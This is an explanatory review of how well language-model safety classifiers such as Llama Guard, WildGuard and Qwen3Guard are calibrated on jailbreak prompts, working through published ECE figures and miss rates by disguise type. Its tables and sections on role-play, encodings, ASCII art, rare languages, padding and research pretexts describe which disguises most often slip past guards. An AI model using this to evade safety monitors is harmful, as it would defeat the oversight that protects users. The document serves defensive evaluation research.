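# Confidence of language-model safety classifiers on jailbreaks and unfamiliar harms

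## How a guard model produces a confidence score

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside a chatbot or another AI system and checks that system's inputs or outputs, and the surrounding software uses its verdict to pass or block the text. Guard models are also called safety classifiers, guardrail models or guards. Most verdicts are based on the probability the guard assigns to the label "unsafe", and a filter can use this probability as well as the label.

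A guard can check the main model's input or its output. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, describes both positions. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, so blocking a prompt also saves the cost of generating an answer. An output guard checks the reply and can catch harmful content produced in response to an innocent-looking request. Some products use only one of the two. Input guards are the most directly exposed to jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests rewritten or wrapped so that a model or filter fails to treat them as harmful.

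### From a label token to a probability

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Most guard models classify using the probabilities from the first step of their answer.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later guard models. Its guard receives an instruction containing a list of harm categories, the conversation, a note on whether to judge the user or the AI, and the required output format. The first token of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The guard's score is the probability of that first token.

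Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, spell out the usual conversion. Take the logits of the two label tokens, $z_{unsafe}$ and $z_{safe}$, ignore the rest of the vocabulary (and whatever information it held), and normalise:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{unsafe}}}{e^{z_{unsafe}} + e^{z_{safe}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{unsafe} - z_{safe})}}$$

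The score p depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a gap of a few units is enough to bring it close to 0 or 1. A gap of zero gives p = 0.5, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. Gaps of −2.2 and −4.6 give 0.10 and 0.01.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a variant of this formula for a guard that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates one stated policy. It adds two adjustable constants, a temperature that divides the scores and a term α that pulls the result towards 0.5. Google reported its results with the temperature at 1 and α at 0, which gives the formula above. A few guards write no label. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one that compresses the request, the reply and any image into a single vector and reads a probability from it. This takes little enough computation to repeat after every sentence of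 a streaming answer, and the system stops the answer once the probability reaches a set level. Papers also differ in which label the score refers to. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of how guards respond to paraphrase, a high score means "safe".

Five families of guard come up again and again in the measurements:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, began as a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned on a six-category policy, and has had several successors.
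- Aegis comes from NVIDIA. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, trained Llama Guard further on their own data, which has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous items. The Defensive version counts those items as unsafe, the Permissive version as safe.
- WildGuard, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built largely at the Allen Institute for AI, judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
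- ShieldGemma, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, targets sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech.
- Qwen3Guard has three labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds "controversial" between safe and unsafe, and its strict mode treats that middle label as unsafe while its loose mode treats it as safe. Anyone who wants a single p from this guard has to decide where the middle label goes.

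### Confidence, thresholds and the two errors

Confidence is the probability of the label the guard chose, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. The guard labels an item with p = 0.97 "unsafe" and an item with p = 0.03 "safe", both with confidence 0.97. Confidence can therefore be high even when the unsafe probability, p, is low.

The filter blocks an item when its unsafe probability is at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter follows the guard's label. An operator may set a different threshold, and the filter's decisions can then differ from the guard's labels. For example, with a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks an item at p = 0.4 even though the guard labels it "safe".

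A missed harm is harmful content that the guard labels safe, and a false alarm is harmless content that it labels unsafe. A missed harm is a confident miss if the confidence is above some stated level, such as 0.9. The standard test for false alarms is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts that use words from unsafe ones, such as asking how to kill time, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues made it to test chat models for needless refusals, but guard researchers also use it.

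Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how serious each error is. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools lean towards letting text through, and that clinical or child-safety products lean towards blocking. Suppose an operator considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the guard model gives an item a probability p of being harmful. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, passing the item has an expected loss of 9p and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so blocking is better when p exceeds 0.1. This threshold is right only if about one in ten of the items scored 0.1 is actually harmful.

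### Calibration

That condition is a case of calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level.

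No finite test set has enough items at each exact level to check this directly, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the share of correct predictions, acc($B_m$), and the average confidence, conf($B_m$). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by how many of the $n$ items each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

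Here are ten invented items, six harmful and four harmless, with labels at a threshold of 0.5.

| Item | Truth | p | Guard's label | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.98 | unsafe | 0.98 | yes |
| 2 | harmful | 0.96 | unsafe | 0.96 | yes |
| 3 | harmful | 0.78 | unsafe | 0.78 | yes |
| 4 | harmful | 0.72 | unsafe | 0.72 | yes |
| 5 | harmful | 0.08 | safe | 0.92 | no |
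| 6 | harmful | 0.06 | safe | 0.94 | no |
| 7 | harmless | 0.04 | safe | 0.96 | yes |
| 8 | harmless | 0.03 | safe | 0.97 | yes |
| 9 | harmless | 0.02 | safe | 0.98 | yes |
| 10 | harmless | 0.01 | safe | 0.99 | yes |

With bins of width 0.1, only two bins contain items. Items 3 and 4 fall between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average confidence is 0.75 and both are correct, so the guard is underconfident by 0.25 in this bin. The other eight items fall between 0.9 and 1. Their average confidence is 0.9625, but only six are correct, an accuracy of 0.75, so the guard is overconfident by 0.2125. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the items gives an ECE of 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.2125 = 0.22, or 22%. Because the formula takes absolute values, underconfidence in one bin cannot cancel overconfidence in another.

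The example also shows a weakness of ECE, which does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms, though these are very different failures for a safety filter. Items 5 and 6 are harmful items that the guard confidently labelled safe. If they had instead been harmless items labelled unsafe with confidence 0.92 and 0.94, the ECE would still be 0.22. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's instructions), makes the related criticism that a pooled calibration error does not show where in the score range the miscalibration occurs. Its own measure uses only the confidence of missed attacks.

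Every harmful item in the table has a higher p than every harmless one. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here it is 1.0, the maximum. A guard can therefore rank items perfectly and still be badly calibrated. (A threshold of 0.05 would sort all ten items correctly, but that clean split is an artifact of the invented numbers.) Conversely, on a test set that is half harmful, a guard that returned 0.5 for everything would have an ECE of zero but no ability to rank.

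The same gap between ranking and calibration appears in real data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision is correct, on 13 datasets held out from training. These estimators ranked correct decisions above incorrect ones well, with high AUROC throughout, but the best ECE among them was 0.206. Because the probabilities come from a second model, they don't measure how well any guard is calibrated, but they do show that good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. High accuracy doesn't guarantee it either, as Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Safety Reconstructed*, and most guard papers lead with accuracy-type scores such as F1.

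### What "confidence collapse" means

If a guard model's two logits converged on unfamiliar input, as the phrase "confidence collapse" suggests, p would move towards 0.5. This failure would be fairly benign, because the score would indicate a problem and the system could send everything in the middle range to a person or a stronger model.

On unfamiliar prompts, p could stay near 0 or 1 but stop tracking how often the guard's labels are correct. Suppose that a guard's "safe" labels at confidence 0.95 are right 95 times in 100 on ordinary prompts, but 50 times in 100 on some unfamiliar family of prompts. A log of the scores would look the same in both cases, and only labelled examples of the new family could reveal the difference. Here, "confidence collapse" means this loss of the link between confidence and correctness, whether or not the scores also fall.

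Which of the two happens has to be tested, but there is already reason to take the second seriously. Liu and colleagues plotted the confidence of several guards on a public set of test prompts, and for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Since these guards seldom give middling scores on test prompts, we can't assume they will do so on unfamiliar ones.

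### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar to a guard model because someone has disguised a known harm, because the harm is new to the model, or because the text appears in a new setting. The correct label is easier to determine in some of these cases than in others.

A disguised prompt involves a harm that the guard's policy covers, and only the wording or the wrapping has changed. The correct label is still "unsafe", so these cases are the least ambiguous to score. Most of them come from two test sets. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, has 92,000 labelled examples, both harmful and benign, that include direct requests and adversarial rewrites. Three people labelled each item in its test portion, and their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is full agreement). The final labels are majority votes, so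 some of a guard's apparent errors will be on items that divided the annotators. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built the other test set, HarmBench, to compare attacks on chat models. It has 510 harmful behaviours, and they used it to compare 18 attack methods. Guard researchers use different subsets of HarmBench. Liu and colleagues use 239 of its plain prompts as one test set and a separate set of 602 items with jailbreak wrappers as another. All 239 plain prompts are harmful, so that subset can reveal missed harms but no false alarms, and AUROC is undefined on it.

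A harm can also lie outside the guard's policy or its training data, which makes it less obvious what counts as an error. HarmBench treats requests for copyrighted text as harmful, but the original Llama Guard policy has no category for copyright. Llama Guard was even trained to label harms "safe" when the supplied policy omits them, so that operators could switch categories off. For some harmful training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted every violated category from the instruction and changed the label to "safe". A confident "safe" on an omitted harm is therefore correct under the guard's policy, although it is a missed harm under the test set's labels. But if the policy names a harm that the training data barely covered, a confident "safe" is a mistake.

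In a new setting, the harm may be familiar and stated openly, but the text around it differs from the guard's training data. Examples include multi-turn conversations and an AI agent's tool calls, which are structured commands to run code, search or send a message. Llama Guard's input format accepts multi-turn conversations, but Inan and colleagues built its training set from the opening prompt of each source conversation, paired with new replies from Meta's own models. All of the fine-tuning text was in English. Artificial Analysis argues that future benchmarks should cover tool calls and multi-turn conversations, but its own comparison scored 7,232 single prompts and no replies.

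Real inputs can combine all three. For example, an agent might fetch a web page that contains an encoded request for something no policy lists. If the guard returns p = 0.02, the score alone doesn't show which unfamiliar feature was responsible.

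## What happens to calibration on jailbreak prompts

The main evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured the calibration of guards from 2023 and 2024 on ordinary prompts and on a set of jailbreak prompts. Four of the six guards that can judge prompts had a higher ECE on the jailbreaks. WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% to 34.9%, even though its F1 score on the jailbreaks was 92.8%. A high ECE alone can't show that the guards missed attacks with high confidence, and most of WildGuard's error seems to come from correct labels with middling scores.

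### Nine guards and twelve test sets

Six of the nine guards judge both prompts and replies: three versions of Llama Guard, the two Aegis guards and WildGuard. The other three judge only replies: MD-Judge, from Shanghai AI Lab, and two classifiers that the HarmBench team trained to decide whether an attack had worked. Liu and colleagues left out ShieldGemma because it checks one policy at a time, which doesn't fit test sets that mix many kinds of harm. They also left out commercial moderation services, whose scores are hard to convert into probabilities.

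Of the twelve test sets, seven contain prompts, four contain replies, and the jailbreak set contains both. The share of harmful items varies widely. ToxicChat has 2,853 prompts from users of a public chatbot demo, about 13% of them toxic, while SimpleSafetyTests has 100 handwritten prompts, all harmful. Liu and colleagues scored only the choice between safe and unsafe because the guards' harm categories don't match one another or those of the test sets.

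Liu and colleagues computed expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 equal bins between 0 and 1. With only two labels, the confidence of the chosen label is always at least 0.5, so only the top eight bins can contain anything. Their confidence histograms also start at 0.5.

Calibration was already poor without jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues count an ECE above 10% as poor, and the guards' averages over the seven prompt sets ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. A guard's calibration could also vary widely between sets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set, about as bad as on jailbreaks.

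### Plain prompts and attacked prompts

The jailbreak set has 602 items, which the HarmBench team originally assembled to validate its classifiers. Each item pairs an attack prompt with a chat model's reply. The attacks include GCG, which appends a string of tokens found by automated search, and AutoDAN, which searches for more readable text to wrap around the request.

The table gives each guard's ECE on these attacked prompts, on the 239 plain HarmBench prompts and on SimpleSafetyTests. All figures are percentages.

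| Guard | SimpleSafetyTests (plain) | HarmBench (plain) | HarmBench (attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 32.6 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.5 | 30.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 46.2 |
| WildGuard | 4.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 9.7 | 50.5 | 40.4 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 16.5 | 59.4 | 54.4 |

On HarmBench, the six guards' average calibration error rises from 37.2% on unattacked prompts to 50.8% on attacked ones. The paper reports an average of 54.0% for the attacked prompts because it leaves out WildGuard. Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard get much worse. The original Llama Guard barely changes, and the two Aegis guards improve.

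The plain HarmBench prompts probably explain why the Aegis guards look better calibrated on jailbreaks, since it would be odd for jailbreaks to improve calibration. The plain prompts include requests for copyrighted text, which neither the original Llama Guard's policy nor the Aegis category list covers, so a confident "safe" on those requests may not be a real mistake. The original Llama Guard and the Aegis guards are the three guards with the highest ECE on plain HarmBench prompts. Their ECE is 35 to 43 points lower on SimpleSafetyTests, which covers harms such as self-harm, scams and child abuse. For the other three guards, ECE differs by less than 4 points between the two plain sets.

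With SimpleSafetyTests as the baseline, all six guards are worse calibrated on attacked prompts, by 30 to 39 points. This baseline is also imperfect, because the set is small and its harms are fairly blatant. Still, the apparent improvement of the Aegis guards seems to result from the choice of baseline. The attacks probably did hurt the calibration of all six guards, though the size of the effect is unclear from these data.

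Neither baseline contains the same requests as the attacked set, so any difference mixes the effect of the wrapper with the effect of the request inside it. A cleaner design would test a guard on each request with and without a wrapper, and would wrap harmless requests too. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) includes such a test, but of harmfulness scores taken from inside a model rather than of guards. It uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in plain form and in one of five fixed wrappers. Both kinds of request get the same wrappers, so the wrapper doesn't indicate whether a request is harmful.

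Liu and colleagues did check one simple alternative explanation, which is that guards struggle with attacked prompts because of their length. They split the attacked prompts into three length ranges and recomputed the ECE of the three Llama Guards:

| Guard | Under 200 | 200 to 499 | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.4 | 76.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.4 |

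All three guards have their lowest ECE on the longest prompts, so length doesn't explain their poor calibration on jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaking itself is the cause, which goes slightly further than this comparison supports. Attack methods produce prompts of different typical lengths, so the length groups may also differ in their mix of attacks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a wrapper's intent from that of its odd vocabulary or formatting.

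### Judging the replies instead

The guards were better calibrated when they judged the replies to these attacks. For the six guards that judge both prompts and replies, the average ECE was 20.5% on replies and 50.8% on attacked prompts, and all six had a lower ECE on replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacked prompts are further from the guards' training data than the replies are. This is plausible, since an attack can fill a prompt with strange text and still produce a reply in ordinary prose.

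However, part of the gap may come from the mix of labels. Human annotators judged 270 of the replies harmful and 326 harmless, while the prompts all seem to be harmful. A guard that answered "safe" to everything with confidence 0.95 would be right on 55% of the replies, giving an ECE of about 40%. The same guard would be wrong on every prompt, giving an ECE of 95%, even though it behaved identically in both cases. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* found the same problem with WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. When it recomputed ECE with an equal share of harmful items in every test set, part of the calibration gap turned out to come from differences in that share.

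A second comparison in Liu and colleagues' data avoids most of this problem. They scored nearly the same replies twice, once with the original plain request and once with the attack prompt. The labels also stay almost the same, so the main difference is the prompt the guard sees.

| Guard | Reply ECE with plain request | Reply ECE with attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
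| Llama Guard 3 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| WildGuard | 12.8 | 13.1 |

With the attack prompt, calibration gets worse for four guards and better for five, and the average barely changes (19.8% to 20.3%). So the attack prompt has little consistent effect on calibration when the guard is also given the reply. The two HarmBench classifiers are among those that worsen most, which makes some sense if their job is to compare a reply with a clearly stated request. The result is a little surprising for the Llama Guards, because Liu and colleagues' tests with blank replies found that these guards' verdicts on replies depend heavily on the prompt.

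An output guard's calibration also varies with the chat model it protects. When Liu and colleagues split the replies by the model that wrote them, Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar, and WildGuard's from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala. They suggest that training on replies from a single model generalises badly. The original Llama Guard, for instance, was trained on replies from Meta's own models, and Aegis on replies from Mistral.

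These figures are noisy because each group has only 33 to 69 replies. Splitting a test set also tends to raise ECE, because overconfidence in one group no longer offsets underconfidence in another within the same bin. Aegis-Permissive's ECE averages 27.6% over the ten groups but is 12.1% on the full set.

Liu and colleagues tried the same attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which mostly gave clear refusals that are easy to judge. All nine guards had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's replies, and seven had an ECE below 1% on Claude 2's. On GPT-3.5's replies, ECE ranged from 0% to 39.1%. A low ECE on replies may therefore result from the chat model resisting the attack, and be weak evidence that the guard is well calibrated.

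### Does a high ECE mean confident misses?

Liu and colleagues also report how often the three Llama Guards miss harms and raise false alarms, though only on the ordinary test sets. On all five prompt sets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, each version missed harmful prompts at a higher rate than it flagged harmless ones. On WildGuardMix, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% and flagged 4.4%. The same pattern holds for replies, except that Llama Guard 3 flagged 35.3% of the harmless HarmBench replies and missed only 3.7% of the harmful ones.

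Liu and colleagues take the high miss rates as a sign that the guards are overconfident in the label "safe". But a miss rate depends only on the labels, so a harm missed with confidence 0.51 raises it as much as one missed with confidence 0.99.

Combining the miss rates with ECE tells us more. Confidence can't exceed 1, so within any bin

$$\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m) \le 1 - \text{acc}(B_m)$$

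and the right-hand side is the bin's error rate. Adding up the bins, overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the guard's overall error rate. If ECE is higher than the error rate, the remainder must come from underconfidence, meaning bins in which the guard was right more often than its scores implied.

On a test set where everything is harmful, the error rate is just the miss rate. There are two such plain sets:

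| Guard | SimpleSafetyTests: missed | SimpleSafetyTests: ECE | HarmBench (plain): missed | HarmBench (plain): ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 13.0 | 32.6 | 49.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.0 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 30.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |

ECE is higher than the miss rate in all six cases. Llama Guard 2 missed 8 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, so at least 18.5 points of its 26.5% ECE must come from underconfidence. The mixed sets look similar when false alarms are included. Across the three Llama Guards and seven prompt sets, ECE exceeds the overall error rate in 19 of 21 cases. Unless the published error rates and ECEs come from different sets of predictions, these guards were often right without being sure, though they could still be overconfident when they were wrong.

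WildGuard's result on the attacked prompts is the most open to the opposite interpretation. Liu and colleagues don't give its miss rate or say how many of the 602 prompts they labelled harmful. The natural assumption is that they labelled all of them harmful, because every prompt comes from an attack meant to get a harmful request answered. If so, there are no false alarms, and an F1 of 92.8% corresponds to a miss rate of about 13%.

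The main alternative is that they used the human labels for the replies, which mark only about 45% of the items as harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would then have an F1 of about 62%. To reach 92.8%, a guard would have to predict from the prompt alone which attacks had worked, so the first assumption is much more likely.

With 13% errors and an ECE of 34.9%, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from underconfidence. WildGuard's average confidence on the attacks it caught can't have been above about 75%. This looks more like the benign kind of failure, in which scores drift towards the middle on unfamiliar input. It says nothing about the attacks that WildGuard missed. Here are two invented guards, each facing 100 harmful prompts:

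| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 87, with confidence 0.75 | 87, with confidence 0.67 |
| Missed | 13, with confidence 0.99 | 13, with confidence 0.51 |
| Miss rate | 13% | 13% |
| ECE | 35% | 35% |

Guard B's misses all have an unsafe probability just below the 0.5 threshold, so a slightly lower threshold or a second review would catch them. Guard A's misses have an unsafe probability of 0.01. The two guards are equally consistent with WildGuard's published figures.

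A very high ECE does put some limit on how unsure the errors can be. Each wrong label adds its full confidence to the overconfidence in its bin, and each correct label can offset or add at most 0.5, because confidence is never below 0.5. Writing e for the error rate and c for the average confidence of the wrong labels, this gives

$$\text{ECE} \le e\,c + \frac{1 - e}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{ECE} - \frac{1}{2}}{e}$$

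The bound is only useful when ECE is above 50%. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1% and a miss rate of 49.8% on plain HarmBench prompts, so its labels on the missed harms must have had an average confidence of at least 86%. By the first bound, its correct labels averaged at most 64%. Its average confidence was therefore higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, although many of the errors may be on copyright requests, which its policy doesn't cover.

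The Llama Guards' error rates on the attacked prompts are unknown, but an error rate can't exceed 1, so the average confidence of their errors must be at least as high as the ECE, which is 69% for Llama Guard and 60% for Llama Guard 2. For Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, whose ECEs are below 50%, the bound is uninformative. None of these averages shows that even one miss had a confidence above 0.9. Llama Guard's 86%, for example, could result from every miss having a confidence of 0.86.

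### Newer guards, and the problem with a low ECE

Later work covers newer guards but mostly addresses different questions. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports how well calibrated Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are when they predict from the first few tokens of a reply whether the finished reply will be unsafe. This is harder than the task most of these guards were built for.

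Lek and colleagues tested twelve guards, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, on test sets that weren't used to train their own guard. Qwen3Guard had an average ECE of 13.8%, above the 10% mark. Their own guard, which works differently, had 8.75%. WildGuard's 14.4% comes from a different study with different test sets, so these figures don't show whether calibration has improved since then. Lek and colleagues also don't compare plain prompts with jailbreak prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether newer guards have the same jump in ECE on jailbreaks.

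Lek and colleagues add two measures that help with the weakness of ECE. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the unsafe probability p and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Negative log-likelihood penalizes confident errors much more heavily. For a harmful item, the penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. Qwen3Guard was the best of the twelve classifiers at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but it did less well on both measures, as did WildGuard. Lek and colleagues also count errors made with confidence above 90%.

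A low ECE can also be misleading, which matters more in practice because most traffic to a deployed system is harmless. *Confidently Wrong* proves that a confidently missed attack adds at most 1/N to the ECE of a test set with N items. Adding harmless items that the detector handles well can therefore push the ECE towards zero while the detector still misses the same attacks.

The paper's example is Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that detects injected instructions. The test set had 60 scam or misinformation attacks hidden in documents and 778 harmless documents. Even if the classifier had missed all 60 attacks with complete confidence, those errors would have added only about 7 percentage points to the ECE. The ECE was 6.2%, below Liu and colleagues' 10% mark. On the attacks alone, the unsafe probability was on average 0.91 below the correct value of 1.

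## How role-play, encodings and other disguises affect the score

Some disguises lower a guard's unsafe probability far more than others. In one study that reports scores by type of attack, harmful requests with a string of nonsense attached had an average unsafe probability of 0.79, while those presented as research or teaching all scored below 0.07. Few studies report scores this way. Most report only labels, so they show which disguises cause missed harms but not how confident the guard was. Liu and colleagues measured calibration errors across all attack types combined, so their results don't show how confidence varies by disguise either.

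Research on chat models gives reasons to expect either middling scores or confident "safe" labels for disguised harmful requests. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) found that jailbreak prompts lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts in a model's internal representations. A guard that represented them the same way would give them middling scores. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead describes disguises as moving a harmful request's representation close to those of harmless requests, which would lead a guard to label the request "safe" with confidence. Both studies concern a chat model's own refusals, so only measurements on guards can show which outcome occurs.

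### Miss rates by disguise

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, gives the most detailed breakdown. It applies the same set of jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, which shows whether a system reacts to the request or to the jailbreak technique. It tests 14 general-purpose models, prompted to judge harmfulness, and five dedicated jailbreak detectors, most of them small classifiers trained to recognise attacks. The table gives the median for each group, in percent.

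| Disguise | General models: missed | General models: false alarms | Detectors: missed | Detectors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, authority, hypotheticals | 14.1 | 16.8 | 29.5 | 70.0 |
| Encoding | 8.6 | 2.1 | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Altered spelling of key words | 9.0 | 0.5 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| ASCII art | 89.9 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 44.0 |
| Less common languages | 19.8 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 8.1 |
| Harmless padding, request at the end | 8.3 | 0.5 | 94.4 | 1.0 |
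| Harmless padding, request earlier | 10.6 | 1.0 | 93.5 | 5.0 |
| Nonsense suffix | 9.2 | 0.0 | 89.7 | 4.0 |

Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task, so they did not test Llama Guard, WildGuard or similar guards on these prompts. They also recorded only verdicts. The table therefore indicates which disguises are hard to see through, but it does not directly measure a guard's p.

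### Role-play and fictional framing

A role-play prompt asks the model to play a character or sets the request inside a story. The harmful request often stays in plain words, so a safety classifier can still recognise it unless the fiction changes how the classifier scores it. Many of these prompts circulate publicly, so the classifier can recognise the role-play text too.

Some detectors seem to recognise little else. Within this group of disguises, the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 70.5% of the harmful requests and 70.0% of the harmless ones. PIGuard, another detector, flagged 91% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones. (The group also includes appeals to authority and hypothetical questions, so these aren't figures for role-play alone.)

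The earlier BELLS study found the reverse side of this behaviour. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five specialised systems and six general models on 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and on more than 5,000 disguised ones. LLM Guard, an open-source detector, caught 79.9% of the disguised harmful prompts but only 0.2% of the plain ones. The original Prompt Guard caught 54.5% and 4.9%. GPT-4, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, caught about 87% of both. (The paper's summary table appears to have the headings for disguised and plain prompts swapped, since its separate breakdown of plain prompts gives LLM Guard almost nothing but zeros.)

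In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about the study, the BELLS team write that such systems flag any question in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect attacks, but Mariaccia and colleagues also tested them outside that role because a real filter receives plain harmful requests as well as attacks. An operator who reads such a detector's score as the probability that a prompt is unsafe will be misled, because a score of 0.01 on a plain harmful request means only that the text doesn't look like an attack.

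*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) gives miss rates for ten dedicated guard models, including versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. On two public collections of jailbreaks, the guards labelled about 45% of the prompts safe on average. On plain requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, the figure was 8% to 24%, depending on the kind of harm. Most of the 291 prompts that at least seven guards got wrong were role-play scenarios or requests framed as research. None of these studies gives scores for role-play, so it is unknown whether the guards made these errors with low or high confidence.

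### Professional and academic pretexts

A pretext gives the request a respectable purpose, such as a security audit or a research project. The request often contains no openly harmful words, so the guard has to infer the harm from how the answer could be used.

The guards Young tested did worst on prompts framed as business or research requests. They labelled 87% of the business-framed prompts safe and 74% of the research-framed ones, though there were only 28 and 47 of these, respectively. Both groups belong to a set of 145 prompts that Young's team wrote for the study. The other 1,300 came from published datasets. Young's main finding is that the guards were much less accurate on the new prompts than on the published ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

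The published portion includes 500 harmless conversations and the new one only ten harmless prompts, so a guard that passes nearly everything scores much better on the published portion. To adjust the comparison for this, the last two columns give accuracy on the harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals. Ranges appear because Young gives no separate results for the ten harmless new prompts. All figures are percentages.

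| Guard | Published, all | New, all | Published, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 48 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 49 | 19–26 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 59 | 47–55 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 33 | 24–32 |
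| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19–27 |

The drop is real for the guards that do best on published prompts, with Qwen3Guard losing at least 53 points on harmful prompts and WildGuard about 40 or more. But Llama Guard 3 8B does about equally badly on both portions, so its reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless conversations. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young says generalises best, is also about equally accurate on both, at roughly 50%. It labelled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts safe, which suggests that many of its other errors were answers with no readable verdict.

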